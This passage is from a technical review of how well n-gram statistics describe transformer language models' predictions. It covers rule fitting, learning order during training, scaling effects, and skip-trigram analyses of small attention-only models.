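The full rule set also includes some nearly absurd rules. A rule whose pattern matches only one place in the training data gives probability 1 to whatever came next there. In one of Nguyen's worked examples from Wikipedia, a passage about a music video, one of the rules closest to the transformer's prediction keeps the tokens "MT", "February" and "5", puts wildcards between them, and matches only once. The transformer is unlikely to have used that statistic. Other rules in the same examples have hundreds of matches and look much more natural.

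### The missing comparison

The study lacks a null comparison, in which the same rules would be chosen in the same way to fit predictions that should have no special connection with them. If the rules matched 70% of those predictions, most of the 78% would be due to the flexibility of the rule set. If they matched only 30%, the 78% would be strong evidence of n-gram-like structure in the transformer's output.

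False matches from testing many candidates are a well-known problem in other fields. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because they had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks is prone to the same mistake, since the chance of finding a spurious explanation that fits grows with the number and complexity of the candidates. It recommends running each method on a system that lacks the structure in question, such as a network with random weights.

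A comparison of this kind has already cast doubt on one popular measure of interpretability. Sparse autoencoders split a network's internal activity into features, and a language model can then describe each feature and score how well the description fits. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), features from untrained networks can score well too. A good average score is therefore not enough to show that features are meaningful, though those of trained networks may still be.

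For n-gram rules, though, a transformer with random weights would be a poor baseline. An untrained transformer spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so its top token is arbitrary. The rules would rarely match that token, and the trained model would look good just because the baseline is arbitrary. Measured by L∞ distance, however, the untrained model would seem to fit many rules well. Nguyen notes that two distributions can be very close on this measure because both give every token a tiny probability, even if they have little else in common.

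Fitting the rules to another trained model's predictions is more informative, but the choice of model matters. Michaelov and colleagues trained transformers and two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. After the first 80 training steps, the log-probabilities that any two of these models assigned to the test words had a correlation of at least 0.93. If n-gram rules fitted Mamba as well as they fit a transformer, we would learn that the fit isn't peculiar to transformers, but not how much of it comes from choosing rules in hindsight, because the two models' predictions are so similar.

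A better test would use a model trained on quite different text. Another would fit the transformer's prediction at one position with rules built from an unrelated passage. Any agreement would then come from common tokens, such as commas and "the", and from the size of the rule set. This would take little work, since Nguyen released the training data and the n-gram counts, but no published follow-up seems to have run either test.

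*In-Context Language Learning* (2024) reports a related experiment in which transformers read sample strings from a small invented language and had to continue them. The researchers built n-gram models from those samples, not from a training corpus, and compared whole models without picking a rule for each token. Measured by variational distance, the large transformer's predictions were closer to a trigram model (0.21) than to the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard statistical method for inferring hidden states (0.31), or to the true distribution of the language (0.36). The other neural networks tested were less like n-gram models than the transformers were. The result is easier to interpret because the experiment included alternatives that could have matched the transformer better than the n-gram models did, but it may not carry over to counts from a corpus of natural language.

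### Predictions that stay the same across training runs

Nguyen also examined which predictions the rules fit, and this finding depends less on the size of the rule set. Nguyen used five copies of the 160-million-parameter model that differed only in the order of their training data. For a given context, the "model variance" is the variational distance between two copies' predictions, averaged over all pairs of copies. It is near 0 if all five make almost the same prediction and near 1 if their predictions barely overlap.

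Nguyen sampled about 6,000 seven-token contexts from TinyStories, ranging from very common ones to those that occur only once. For each context, Nguyen looked for the ending whose n-gram prediction was closest on average to those of the five models. This test is stricter than the one above because the eight endings are the only candidates and the same rule must be used for all five models.

The model's predictions were generally closer to the full seven-token counts for more frequent contexts, which give the model more to learn from, but the fit varied widely among contexts of similar frequency. Even among contexts that occur only once, some predictions were close to the counts and others had almost no overlap with them.

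Variance between the five copies of the model was a better guide to whether an n-gram rule would match. Where the copies agreed, a rule using some ending of the context usually matched their predictions well, even if the full context was rare. A held-out story about a rhinoceros called Roxy suggests why. "Roxy loved" occurs at most four times in the training data, whereas "loved to" occurs 546,806 times. A model can reliably learn what usually follows "loved to" and apply it to Roxy, and every training run will learn much the same thing. The effect is like backoff, though the model may use a different mechanism.

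The pattern was nearly identical for about 6,800 six-token contexts from Wikipedia. It also held for the 691 two-token contexts that open a story in TinyStories. In that small set, Nguyen could check whether frequency would do just as well with the last token counted separately, and it didn't.

The triangle inequality guarantees part of the relationship. If two copies' predictions are 0.6 apart, any rule must be at least 0.3 from one of them, so no single rule can closely fit predictions that vary a lot between runs. The converse, that some n-gram rule is usually close when the copies agree, is an empirical finding and the more important one. Five copies could agree perfectly on a prediction that no rule comes near, e.g. because they had all learned to follow the plot, but this seems to have been uncommon in these experiments.

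However, predictability could confound the relationship between stability across training runs and a good n-gram fit. Some tokens, such as the rest of a long word once it has begun, are so easy to predict that every training run will get them right, and so will the n-gram counts. Stability and a good fit would then occur together merely because the text allows one continuation. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five training runs at each of several model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. By the end of training, the runs agreed closely on very predictable tokens, and they agreed more on frequent tokens and function words than on rare tokens and content words. For tokens with a surprisal from 1 bit to 8 bits or more, predictability made little difference to how well the runs agreed. Easy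 tokens could therefore account for the most stable predictions, but probably not for the whole relationship. Repeating the analysis among contexts of similar predictability would settle the question.

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) asked what makes a token's learning curve similar from run to run. They followed a million tokens through five training runs of a 124-million-parameter model. A token's frequency explained 19.5% of the variance in how much its curve differed between runs. Adding its 5-gram probability explained another 4.2 percentage points, with likelier tokens varying less, and all the predictors together explained 28.1%. The direction is consistent with Nguyen's result, but the effect is small. Nguyen also compares the transformer's whole predicted distribution with the one from the counts, while Chang and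 colleagues use the 5-gram probability of a single token, which can be low even when the two distributions agree closely.

### Describing and explaining

Nguyen claims only to describe the transformer's predictions. A description requires a rule that comes close to a prediction once the prediction is known. An explanation would also show why that rule applies, so that one could predict which rule the transformer will follow in a new context. In Nguyen's terms, the study concerns the form of the predictions and leaves open how the transformer selects among possible forms.

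The story about Roxy has an example of each outcome. It continues "Roxy loved to climb." After "Roxy loved to", the transformer's top choice was "play". The closest rule, which matched a full stop, any one token, and then "loved to", also predicted "play". Both were wrong, which is suggestive because a shared error is harder to attribute to the text being easy. The next sentence begins "She climbed". After "She", the closest rule used "loved to climb", a wildcard, and then "She", and correctly predicted "climbed", but the transformer ranked "would" higher. The method doesn't explain why the full stop should matter in one place and the verb in the other, or show which pattern to try on the next sentence.

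*Position* (2026), a paper on how to study neural networks scientifically, proposes that a claim about how a model works should predict when the model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change its behaviour. The variance finding meets a small part of this standard. Someone who has trained the same model several times can use it to predict where an n-gram rule is likely to fit without counting n-grams, but not which rule will fit. Training a large model several times to learn this is expensive.

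A direct test would be to write a procedure that picks the rule from the context alone, then measure agreement on new text without changing the procedure. The score would fall between that of a simple fixed rule and the 78%, or possibly below the fixed rule if the procedure was bad. The gap between the score and 78% would show how much the description depended on seeing the answer. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) does something similar for parts of a network. It reads rules such as "Vancouver … speaks → English" from the network's attention weights and checks how well they predict when a given internal feature will be active. Because the rules come from the weights, they can turn out to be wrong on new text. They are also incomplete for ordinary transformers, since the method has to ignore the feed-forward layers.

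Nguyen doesn't expect rules about individual tokens to be enough to describe the best language models, which can write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request. He suggests that similar rules might work if they used categories of words instead of specific tokens. Having many more rules to choose from would improve the fit to almost any predictor, so it would be even more important to choose the rules in advance.

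## How does the fit change with training and model size?

Nguyen's agreement figures of 79% and 68% are for transformers at the end of training. Early in training, a language model assigns each token a probability close to its overall frequency, whatever the context. Its predictions then come to resemble those based on bigram counts, trigram counts and so on, while moving away from those based on shorter n-grams. Larger models move further from short n-grams than smaller ones.

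### From frequency to longer n-grams

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Comparing a series of checkpoints with n-gram counts shows when each n-gram length fits best. Chang and colleagues did this for their five training runs of a small GPT-2 model. The models' predictions correlated most strongly with unigram probability at first, then with bigram probability, and so on up to at least 5-grams. Early checkpoints generated short, repetitive phrases, and later ones wrote longer and more coherent text. The models learned frequent tokens sooner than rare ones and were less likely to get worse at predicting them later.

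Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in every model they tested, across 1,418 checkpoints. Many of these came from Pythia, a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released for studies of training. The others came from two sizes of GPT-2 and from the transformer, Mamba and RWKV models that the team trained. Mamba and RWKV keep a running summary of the text instead of attending to each earlier token, so the order doesn't seem to depend on attention.

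For each of 78,000 words in web sentences that were not in any model's training data, Michaelov and colleagues compared the model's log-probability with n-gram log-probabilities for n from 1 to 5. The correlation peaked earliest in training for unigrams and later for each longer n-gram. Correlations with short n-grams fell after their peaks, so the models moved away from short n-gram statistics rather than just adding longer patterns to them.

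The choice of words limits how far the correlations apply to ordinary text. Every test word was a single token, and the sentences contained no capitalised words after the first. This excludes most names, whose first token the ∞-gram predicts badly, and the later tokens of long words, which it predicts well.

Larger Pythia models generally reached each stage sooner, but the smaller of the two GPT-2 models was ahead of the larger one. Training on more text per step did not seem to help, since the Pythia models used about 2 million tokens per step and generally needed more steps than the other models, which used about 0.5 million.

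### Where the 98% comes from

Michaelov and colleagues' figure of up to 98% of variance explained comes from an early stage of training. To get it, they fitted a regression at each checkpoint:

log P_model(w) = b₀ + b₁ log P₁(w) + b₂ log P₅(w | context) + b₃ sim(w, context)

P₁ is the word's frequency and P₅ is its 5-gram probability. The last term measures how similar the word is in meaning to its context, using vectors that are close together for words with similar uses. It is the cosine of the angle between the word's vector and the average vector of the context, so "pilot" would score higher after a sentence about aeroplanes than after one about furniture.

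The regression is useful because the three measures are correlated. Common words tend to have high 5-gram probabilities, for instance, so a correlation with 5-gram probability might only reflect word frequency. Each coefficient estimates the effect of one measure with the other two held fixed. Michaelov and colleagues rescaled all the variables to have the same spread so the coefficients can be compared.

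They describe three phases. In the first, the frequency coefficient rises steeply from about zero, the similarity coefficient also rises, and the 5-gram coefficient dips slightly below zero. In the second, the frequency coefficient falls and the 5-gram coefficient rises. In the third, both level off.

The regression fits best when the frequency coefficient peaks, with an R² between 0.86 and 0.98 depending on the model. The highest values come from models that have learned little beyond word frequency, because a model that ignored context completely and gave every word its overall frequency would have an R² of 1.

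After the peak, the fit falls sharply, then stabilizes in models with fewer than about 500 million parameters. It falls furthest in the largest models, though never below 0.5. For a large, fully trained model, "at least half the variance" is a fairer summary than 98%. These results barely changed when Michaelov and colleagues applied the fitted regressions to another 39,000 words.

By the time the fit is falling, the larger models already outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the unexplained variance reflects more complex cues. Some of it could also come from n-grams longer than five words, which the regression leaves out.

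The coefficient for word frequency stays positive through the end of training, which Michaelov and colleagues interpret as models giving too much weight to common words. But a 5-gram estimate based on two or three occurrences is unreliable, so a good predictor should also rely partly on frequency in those cases, as interpolated n-gram models do. The positive coefficient may therefore reflect the weakness of the 5-gram estimate as much as a bias in the models.

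Evidence from inside the network also suggests that it keeps using frequency late in training, long after its predictions stop looking like the unigram distribution. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, studied 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They trained simple linear readouts, called probes, to recover n-gram statistics from the network's internal activity, then measured how strongly the prediction loss depended on the directions the probes used, compared with those of control probes trained on random values. For unigram and bigram probability, this measure began to rise at step 16, earlier than for the other properties they tested. In one layer of the larger model, the measure for frequency peaked early, dropped, then rose again and ended high.

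### Text made only of short n-grams

Natural text contains patterns of every length, which makes it hard to see which ones a model relies on. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, avoided this problem by testing Pythia models on text sampled from n-gram models of Pythia's training data. Text sampled from a bigram model looks like Shannon's "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Each word fits the one before it, but the text has no longer patterns. No model can predict such text better than the bigram model itself, whose average loss equals its entropy of 2.04 bits per byte. For unigram text, the lowest possible average loss is 2.89 bits per byte.

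The models' loss on both kinds of text fell to a first low between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. Training lasted 143,000 steps, so the first low came within the first 0.2%. Unigram loss reached its first low before bigram loss did, which is consistent with the order that Michaelov and colleagues later found in natural text.

The rise in loss makes sense if the models had begun to rely on longer patterns. A model that uses a sentence's subject and topic to predict words will make worse predictions when the text has neither. Loss on 3-gram text stayed flat for a while at the same stage, so the effect may be weaker for that text.

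Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from the prompt. If a model learns a sample's statistics from the text so far, its loss should be lower near the end of the sample than near the start. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, early checkpoints had about the same loss throughout. After step 8,000, loss on bigram text fell as the sample went on. Loss on unigram text had begun to do so to some extent by step 1,000. The timing supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. A late checkpoint could do well on bigram text by learning the statistics from the sample, without having kept the bigram statistics of its training data.

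A longer n-gram has more tokens and also spans more text, because its tokens have to be adjacent. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) varied only the number of tokens. They trained simplified transformers that could represent the joint effect of at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens, wherever those tokens appeared. They then had each model rewrite real stories token by token. One story from the three-token model includes the words "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

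Rende and colleagues then trained a standard transformer to fill in missing words in the original TinyStories and tested it on the rewritten versions. Its loss on the three-token version hardly changed after 10,000 steps. On the nine-token version, the loss stopped improving after about 30,000 steps, and on the 33-token version it was still falling at the end of training. A small GPT model that predicted the next token showed a similar pattern. Transformers thus seem to learn patterns that involve few tokens first, even when those tokens can be far apart. But the rewriting started from real sentences, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the original structure survived.

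### Nguyen's learning curves and a test for overfitting

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen followed the 160-million-parameter TinyStories model through training and measured the variational distance between its predictions and the closest n-gram rule. When the rules could use at most four tokens of context, the distance fell and later rose again. With a limit of six or seven tokens, it kept falling until training ended. Choosing the closest rule after seeing the model's predictions makes the fit look better at any one checkpoint, but it can't explain the rise, because the same rules were available at every checkpoint.

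The closest rule also became more accurate over time, with its most likely token more often being the actual next token. Nguyen takes this to mean that the model gets better at implicitly selecting rules. However, the method picks whichever rule is most like the model, so the chosen rule would probably become more accurate anyway as the model does.

Nguyen also used short contexts to detect overfitting, which happens when a model keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. The usual way to detect it is to check the loss on text held out from training. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten epochs, or passes through the data, long enough for it to overfit. He then measured its loss when it could see only the last one to seven tokens.

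With full context, the loss kept falling on the training stories but rose on new ones. With two to seven tokens of context, the losses on both sets of stories stayed close together and eventually rose. Nguyen attributes this to the model devoting its capacity to memorising whole stories and losing some of what it had learned about short sequences, which carry over to new stories. He therefore proposes stopping training when the loss on short pieces of the training text starts to rise, which requires no held-out text.

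The test could indicate overfitting in a model that isn't overfitting. Most tokens in training come with a long context, so a model might get worse at short contexts just because they are rare in training. In another of Nguyen's experiments, an ordinary transformer shown a single token matched the bigram counts less closely than a transformer trained to use only one token. The overfitting experiment followed a model that did overfit, so it doesn't show whether short-context loss also rises in a model that keeps improving on new text.

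### Why short n-grams come first

Transformers, Mamba and RWKV all learn n-grams in the same order, which suggests that the order depends more on the data and the training objective than on any one architecture. One proposed explanation is the distributional simplicity bias, the idea that neural networks first learn the simplest statistics of their data, such as averages, then relationships between pairs of variables, and only later more complex ones.

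The idea came from research on image classifiers. In one test, Belrose and colleagues edited small pictures so that their average pixel values, and the way pixels vary together, matched those of a different class. For example, a picture of an aeroplane could be given the statistics of bird pictures while still showing an aeroplane. Partway through training, one type of network put over 40% of the edited pictures in the class whose statistics they had been given. By the end of training, networks made this mistake much less often.

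To apply the idea to text, Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies are moments, the family of statistics that includes averages and correlations. Suppose we represent a text as a list with one entry for every combination of position and vocabulary token. An entry is 1 if that token is at that position and 0 otherwise.

In the three-sentence corpus about Sam, "I" opens the first and third sentences, so its entry for first position is 1, 0 and 1. The average is 2/3, the frequency of "I" in that position. Only the first sentence has "am" in second position, so that entry is 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying the two entries in each sentence and averaging the results gives 1/3, the share of sentences that begin with "I am". An average of single entries is a unigram frequency, an average of products of two entries is a bigram frequency, and so on. The theorem also counts pairs with a gap between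 them as bigrams. If two bodies of text have the same n-gram frequencies up to some length, their corresponding moments are therefore equal, and a network can't use those moments to distinguish them.

An expansion of the loss then suggests why the lower moments matter first. For a single input x with mean μ, the average loss is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + ½ L″(μ) E[(x − μ)²] + ⅙ L‴(μ) E[(x − μ)³] + …

Each term in the expansion is a moment of the data multiplied by a derivative of the loss and divided by a factorial (2, 6, 24 and so on). In an untrained network, the derivatives have no particular relationship to the data, and the growing divisors keep the later terms small. Training can therefore reduce the loss most easily through the early terms. As training continues, the derivatives adapt to the data and the later terms can become important. Belrose and colleagues offer this argument as motivation,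 not proof. It assumes that the loss function is smooth enough to expand in this way and that the higher derivatives don't start out very large.

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived formulas for the weights of a transformer early in training. Their transformer has attention layers but no feed-forward layers, and its weights start close to zero. It therefore begins by giving each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of 1/V. The first training step changes the score of token j after token i in proportion to

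P(i) P(j | i) − P(i) / V

The first part is the frequency of the pair "i j" in the corpus, and the second is the frequency it would have if every token were equally likely to follow i. The first step therefore writes a table of bigram frequencies into the output weights.

Information from earlier tokens takes longer to affect predictions because it passes through several sets of weights that all start near zero. After s steps with learning rate η, the bigram table has a coefficient of sη. The weights that determine what attention passes on have a coefficient proportional to η², and those that determine which tokens it attends to have one proportional to η⁴. With five steps and a learning rate of 0.005, the three coefficients are about 0.025, 0.00025 and 0.00000002. The comparison is rough because they multiply different matrices, but the coefficients differ by orders of magnitude.

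For a three-layer model that reads 200 tokens at this learning rate, the theorem guarantees the approximation for only about the first five steps. In experiments on TinyStories, the approximation lasted much longer. Im and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the actual and predicted weights, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. At a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 epochs, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. They also tested a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, which does have feed-forward layers. Its internal associations between tokens initially matched the formulas closely in nearly every layer, then diverged from them, starting with the earlier layers.

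The formulas don't explain why models learn unigram statistics before bigram statistics, since the first step already produces a bigram table. This may be because the simplified model stores separate output weights for each token. In an ordinary transformer the embeddings overlap, so learning what follows one token also changes the predictions after others, and the network may learn overall token frequencies sooner.

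The 2026 paper *Position* raises the simpler possibility that training just favours whatever patterns occur most often, and that the most common patterns in natural data happen to be simple. This is hard to rule out for n-grams because a longer n-gram can never be more frequent than a shorter one inside it. For example, every occurrence of "I am Sam" is also an occurrence of "I am".

Some evidence supports the frequency explanation. Chang and colleagues found that models learn common tokens earlier, and the formula for the first training step contains P(i), so bigrams that begin with common tokens develop fastest. But the same theory predicts a delay for information from earlier tokens, however common the pattern is. Both explanations could be partly right. To separate them, researchers could compare how early a model learns rare bigrams and long passages that occur thousands of times, such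 as the text of a software licence. If the model learned the licence first, frequency would be the better explanation.

### Larger models

Michaelov and colleagues found that, by the end of training, small models correlate with longer n-grams almost as strongly as large models do. The main difference is that small models also remain correlated with short n-grams, whereas large models become less so. Small models may lack the capacity to learn much beyond short patterns.

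Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found a similar drift using sentences with the last word missing, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". They compared how Pythia models and a 5-gram model ranked possible next words. The rank correlation was highest for the 70-million-parameter model, at 0.57, and fell to 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. For the sentence about bees, the 160-million-parameter model's five most likely continuations included "new", which is common after "a" but has little to do with bees. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's top five included "colony" and a word piece that was probably the start of "wasp".

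The larger models' answers were also closer to people's, which had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the 5-gram scores. This suggests that large models follow the counts less closely because they use the sentence's meaning better. But the exact correlations depend on the materials. Jacobs and Grobol counted 5-grams in Wikipedia instead of the models' training data, and nearly all their sentence openings were seven to ten words long.

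Nguyen's overall fit, by contrast, hardly changes with size. On TinyStories, with the full set of rules, the closest rule matched the model's top token 77.9% of the time at 160 million parameters and 78.2% at 1.4 billion. On Wikipedia, the figures were 63.8% and 65.0%. But the fit at different context lengths does drift with size. The table gives the average variational distance to the closest rule for models trained for one epoch.

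| Context tokens the rules can use | TinyStories, 160M | TinyStories, 1.4B | Wikipedia, 160M | Wikipedia, 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.692 | 0.718 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
| 3 | 0.460 | 0.486 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| 5 | 0.347 | 0.359 | 0.445 | 0.446 |
| 7 | 0.275 | 0.274 | 0.397 | 0.388 |

The larger model is further from the rules when they can use only one or three tokens. With seven tokens, the difference disappears on TinyStories and slightly reverses on Wikipedia. The fit seems stable across model sizes only because Nguyen's headline figures use the longest contexts. Larger models also tend to be more confident, and rules with long contexts often give one token all the probability, so confidence alone could explain the slight reversal.

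Liu and colleagues studied much longer matches, using text the models generated. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a document and had it continue by always choosing the most likely token. They checked how well the ∞-gram predicted the generated text. In general, larger models generated text with slightly longer matches in the corpus, and the ∞-gram predicted it better. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models memorise more and tend to copy more.

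This is compatible with a drift away from short n-grams. A model that has memorised a passage will follow it even where the last two or three words are usually followed by a different word, so copying can make the model agree more with the ∞-gram and less with a trigram model. The tests also differed in that Michaelov and colleagues used sentences that were absent from the training data, while Liu and colleagues let each model write its own text, which gave it the chance to reproduce familiar passages. Always choosing the most likely token probably exaggerates the effect, since text generated this way had longer matches than human writing.

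If larger models memorize more of their training text, adding n-gram counts should improve them less. Liu and colleagues' results for mixing the ∞-gram with a neural model support this. The mixture closed 42% of the gap to perfect perplexity for the smallest GPT-2 model and 34% for the largest. For GPT-Neo, which was trained on the same text that supplied the counts, the gain fell from 25% at 125 million parameters to 15% at 2.7 billion. The trend holds only within a model family. A GPT-2 model with 1.6 billion parameters gained more than twice as much as a slightly smaller GPT-Neo model, probably because GPT-2 was trained on different text.

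Larger models may retain short n-gram statistics even after their predictions move away from them. Late in training, the smaller Pythia models got worse again at predicting Belrose and colleagues' n-gram text, while the larger ones did not. Belrose and colleagues speculate that large networks have enough capacity to keep the early statistics alongside what they learn later, though better in-context learning could produce the same result. Michaelov and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which larger models still tended to continue with a common word sequence where it was wrong, sometimes more than smaller models did.

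## Which n-gram functions can a transformer compute, and where does it exceed them?

A good fit to n-gram counts does not show how a transformer arrives at its predictions. In a very small transformer, researchers can work this out from the weights. A model with no layers can only approximate bigram statistics. One attention layer adds patterns that link the current token to an earlier one. An earlier token's influence also shrinks when other tokens receive more attention, an effect that no sum of such patterns can reproduce. Larger transformers can in principle represent any n-gram model, but they learn some kinds much better than others.

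### No layers: a compressed bigram table

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, began with a transformer that has no layers at all. Only two matrices remain. The embedding matrix W_E gives the current token B a list of d numbers, e_B, and the unembedding matrix W_U gives each possible next token C another list, u_C. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the score for C,

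score(C) = u_C · e_B

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The matrix product W_U W_E contains these scores for every pair of tokens. Nothing carries information from earlier positions, so the best this model can do is to approximate the log-probabilities in a bigram table.

The model usually can't match the bigram table exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion bigram entries, while the embedding and output matrices have only 100 million parameters if the embedding dimension d is 1,000. For example, if the text repeats "a b c" and d is 1, each score is the product of two numbers, the current token's embedding and the next token's output value u. A positive embedding gives the highest score to the token with the largest u, and a negative embedding gives it to the token with the smallest. The token with the middle value can never have the highest score on its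 own, so the model can't learn the cycle. With d = 2 it can, because the three output vectors can point in different directions and each token's embedding can point towards the output vector of the token that follows it.

The general limit is called the softmax bottleneck. As *MultiHashFormer* (2026) explains, if the hidden dimension d is too small, no choice of weights gives the true distribution in every context. Softmax also gives every token a nonzero probability, so the model can only approximate the zeros in a table of counts.

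Every transformer includes the product W_U W_E, because the current token's embedding also reaches the output without passing through any layer. In larger models, other components predict much of what follows a token, and this direct path predicts some of the rest. Elhage and colleagues found that this path often seems to store token pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

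### One attention layer: skip-trigrams

An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. Each has its own weights and adds its own result to the network's state. Elhage and colleagues studied one-layer models without feed-forward networks and showed that one can rewrite each head as two tables, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

- **The query–key (QK) table**, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, determines where the head looks. The entry QK(B, A) is the score that the current token B gives to an earlier token A.
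- **The output–value (OV) table**, W_U W_OV W_E, determines what the head writes. The entry OV(C, A) is the amount that full attention to A would add to the score of the next token C.

W_QK and W_OV are the head's own weights, and the matrices on either side translate them into statements about tokens. Leaving position aside, the head's attention to A is

a(A) = exp QK(B, A) / Σ exp QK(B, X)

where the sum runs over every token X in the context, including B. The score of a possible next token is then

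score(C) = u_C · e_B + Σ a(A) × OV(C, A)

where this sum runs over all heads and all tokens in the context. The first term is the approximate bigram table. Each of the others involves an earlier token A, the current token B and a next token C, which makes it a skip-trigram, "A … B C". If a head attends to "keep" when the current token is "in", and attention to "keep" raises the score of "mind", the head implements "keep … in mind". The gap can have any length, whereas each wildcard in Nguyen's rules stands for exactly one token.

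Many of the largest entries in these tables correspond to copying a token from earlier in the text. Some of this copying depends on how the tokeniser splits words. For example, "Ralph" is a single token after a space, but it becomes "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark. Some heads attend from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the score of "alph". In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, as measured by whether groups of tokens tend to raise their own scores. Elhage and colleagues regard this measure as strong evidence of copying but not proof.

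Other skip-trigrams record facts or formats. For example, "Israel … K" raises the score of "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. A few heads attend mainly by position, such as to the previous token.

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a one-layer language model trained on children's stories that also had a simplified feed-forward step. In one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights for skip-trigrams ending in a quotation mark linked a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" to a comma or colon and then the quotation mark.

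### Combinations that one head can't separate

For each skip-trigram, a head multiplies a number that depends on A and B by one that depends on A and C, so it can't single out a particular combination of all three. Elhage and colleagues call some of the results "bugs". For example, a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

With invented numbers, suppose that full attention to "keep" adds 5 to the score of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay":

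| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| at | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The head favours "mind" over "bay" after both words. Changing the attention changes the size of the preference but never its direction.

Other parts of the model can compensate for this problem. The direct path can lower the score for "mind" and raise the score for "bay" whenever the current token is "at", which does little harm elsewhere because "at mind" is rare in any context. Two heads could also split the phrases, with one attending to "keep" from "in" and the other from "at". Elhage and colleagues think the shared entries probably help the model overall despite the bugs, since one head can handle many phrases. They found such bugs often, but they didn't measure how much the bugs add to the model's loss or whether they persist in larger models.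 *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proposes a form of attention with terms for three tokens at once, which could raise the score for "keep … in mind" without also raising it for "keep … in bay".

### Attending to one token means attending less to another

Elhage and colleagues described one-layer attention-only models as ensembles of bigram and skip-trigram models, whose tables one can read directly from the model's weights. In 2023 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected that this isn't mathematically true, because each head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so the weight on any one token depends on all the others. Elhage and colleagues had mentioned this dependence in a footnote but hadn't pursued it.

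Shlegeris gave an example with only four possible strings:

- A C Q T
- A D Q F
- B C Q F
- B D Q T

The task is to predict the fourth letter from the first three. If the strings are equally common, no single earlier letter helps. Half the strings that begin with A end in T, as do half of those that begin with B, half of those with C in second place, and half of those with D in second place. The third letter is always Q.

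No sum of skip-trigrams can solve this, even one that takes account of position. Let s be the score of T minus the score of F. In a sum of skip-trigrams, the first letter contributes some amount f, the second contributes some amount g, and Q contributes a constant k. Correct predictions require s to be positive for "A C" and "B D" and negative for "A D" and "B C". But

s(A C) + s(B D) = 2k + f(A) + f(B) + g(C) + g(D) = s(A D) + s(B C)

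so a positive number would have to equal a negative one.

Two attention heads can solve the problem in one layer. The first head attends from Q and gives B a very high attention score, C and D a score of 0, and A and Q very low scores. It writes T if it attends to C, F if it attends to D, and nothing if it attends to B. The second head swaps the roles of A and B, and writes F for C and T for D.

| Context | First head attends to | It writes | Second head attends to | It writes | Prediction |
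|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C Q | C | T | A | nothing | T |
| A D Q | D | F | A | nothing | F |
| B C Q | B | nothing | C | F | F |
| B D Q | B | nothing | D | T | T |

With scores of 10, 0 and −10, the first head puts over 99.9% of its attention on C in the first context and less than 0.01% in the third. The entries for C are the same in both contexts, but in the third, B switches the head off by taking the attention that C would otherwise get.

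The same mechanism affects repeated words. Suppose a head gives "keep" and a start marker equal scores and writes nothing for the marker. If the context contains only the marker and one "keep", then "keep" gets half the attention. Two copies get two-thirds in total, and three get three-quarters. Each extra copy therefore adds less to the head's output, whereas a sum of skip-trigrams would add the same amount for every copy.

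A longer skip pattern that includes both earlier letters would handle Shlegeris's four strings. But for any fixed number of tokens per pattern, a one-layer attention-only transformer can solve some tasks that a sum of such patterns can't, if the transformer can have as many heads and as large a vocabulary as the task needs.

### Can one read a model without its data?

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, accepted the example and described it as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared it to proteins that bind to one another with different strengths. A protein that binds more strongly can block another. A table of binding strengths is still correct, but one has to remember that the entries interact. Olah said he had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but hadn't realised that this could produce behaviour like that in the example. He also explained that "independent" in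 the paper referred to the heads, not to the skip-trigrams within a head.

The mathematics is no longer in dispute. The QK and OV tables, together with the softmax rule, fully specify what a head does, but a list of skip-trigrams with their strengths added together does not. Shlegeris and Olah still disagreed about how much a person can learn from the tables' entries, and about how much that depends on the text the model processes.

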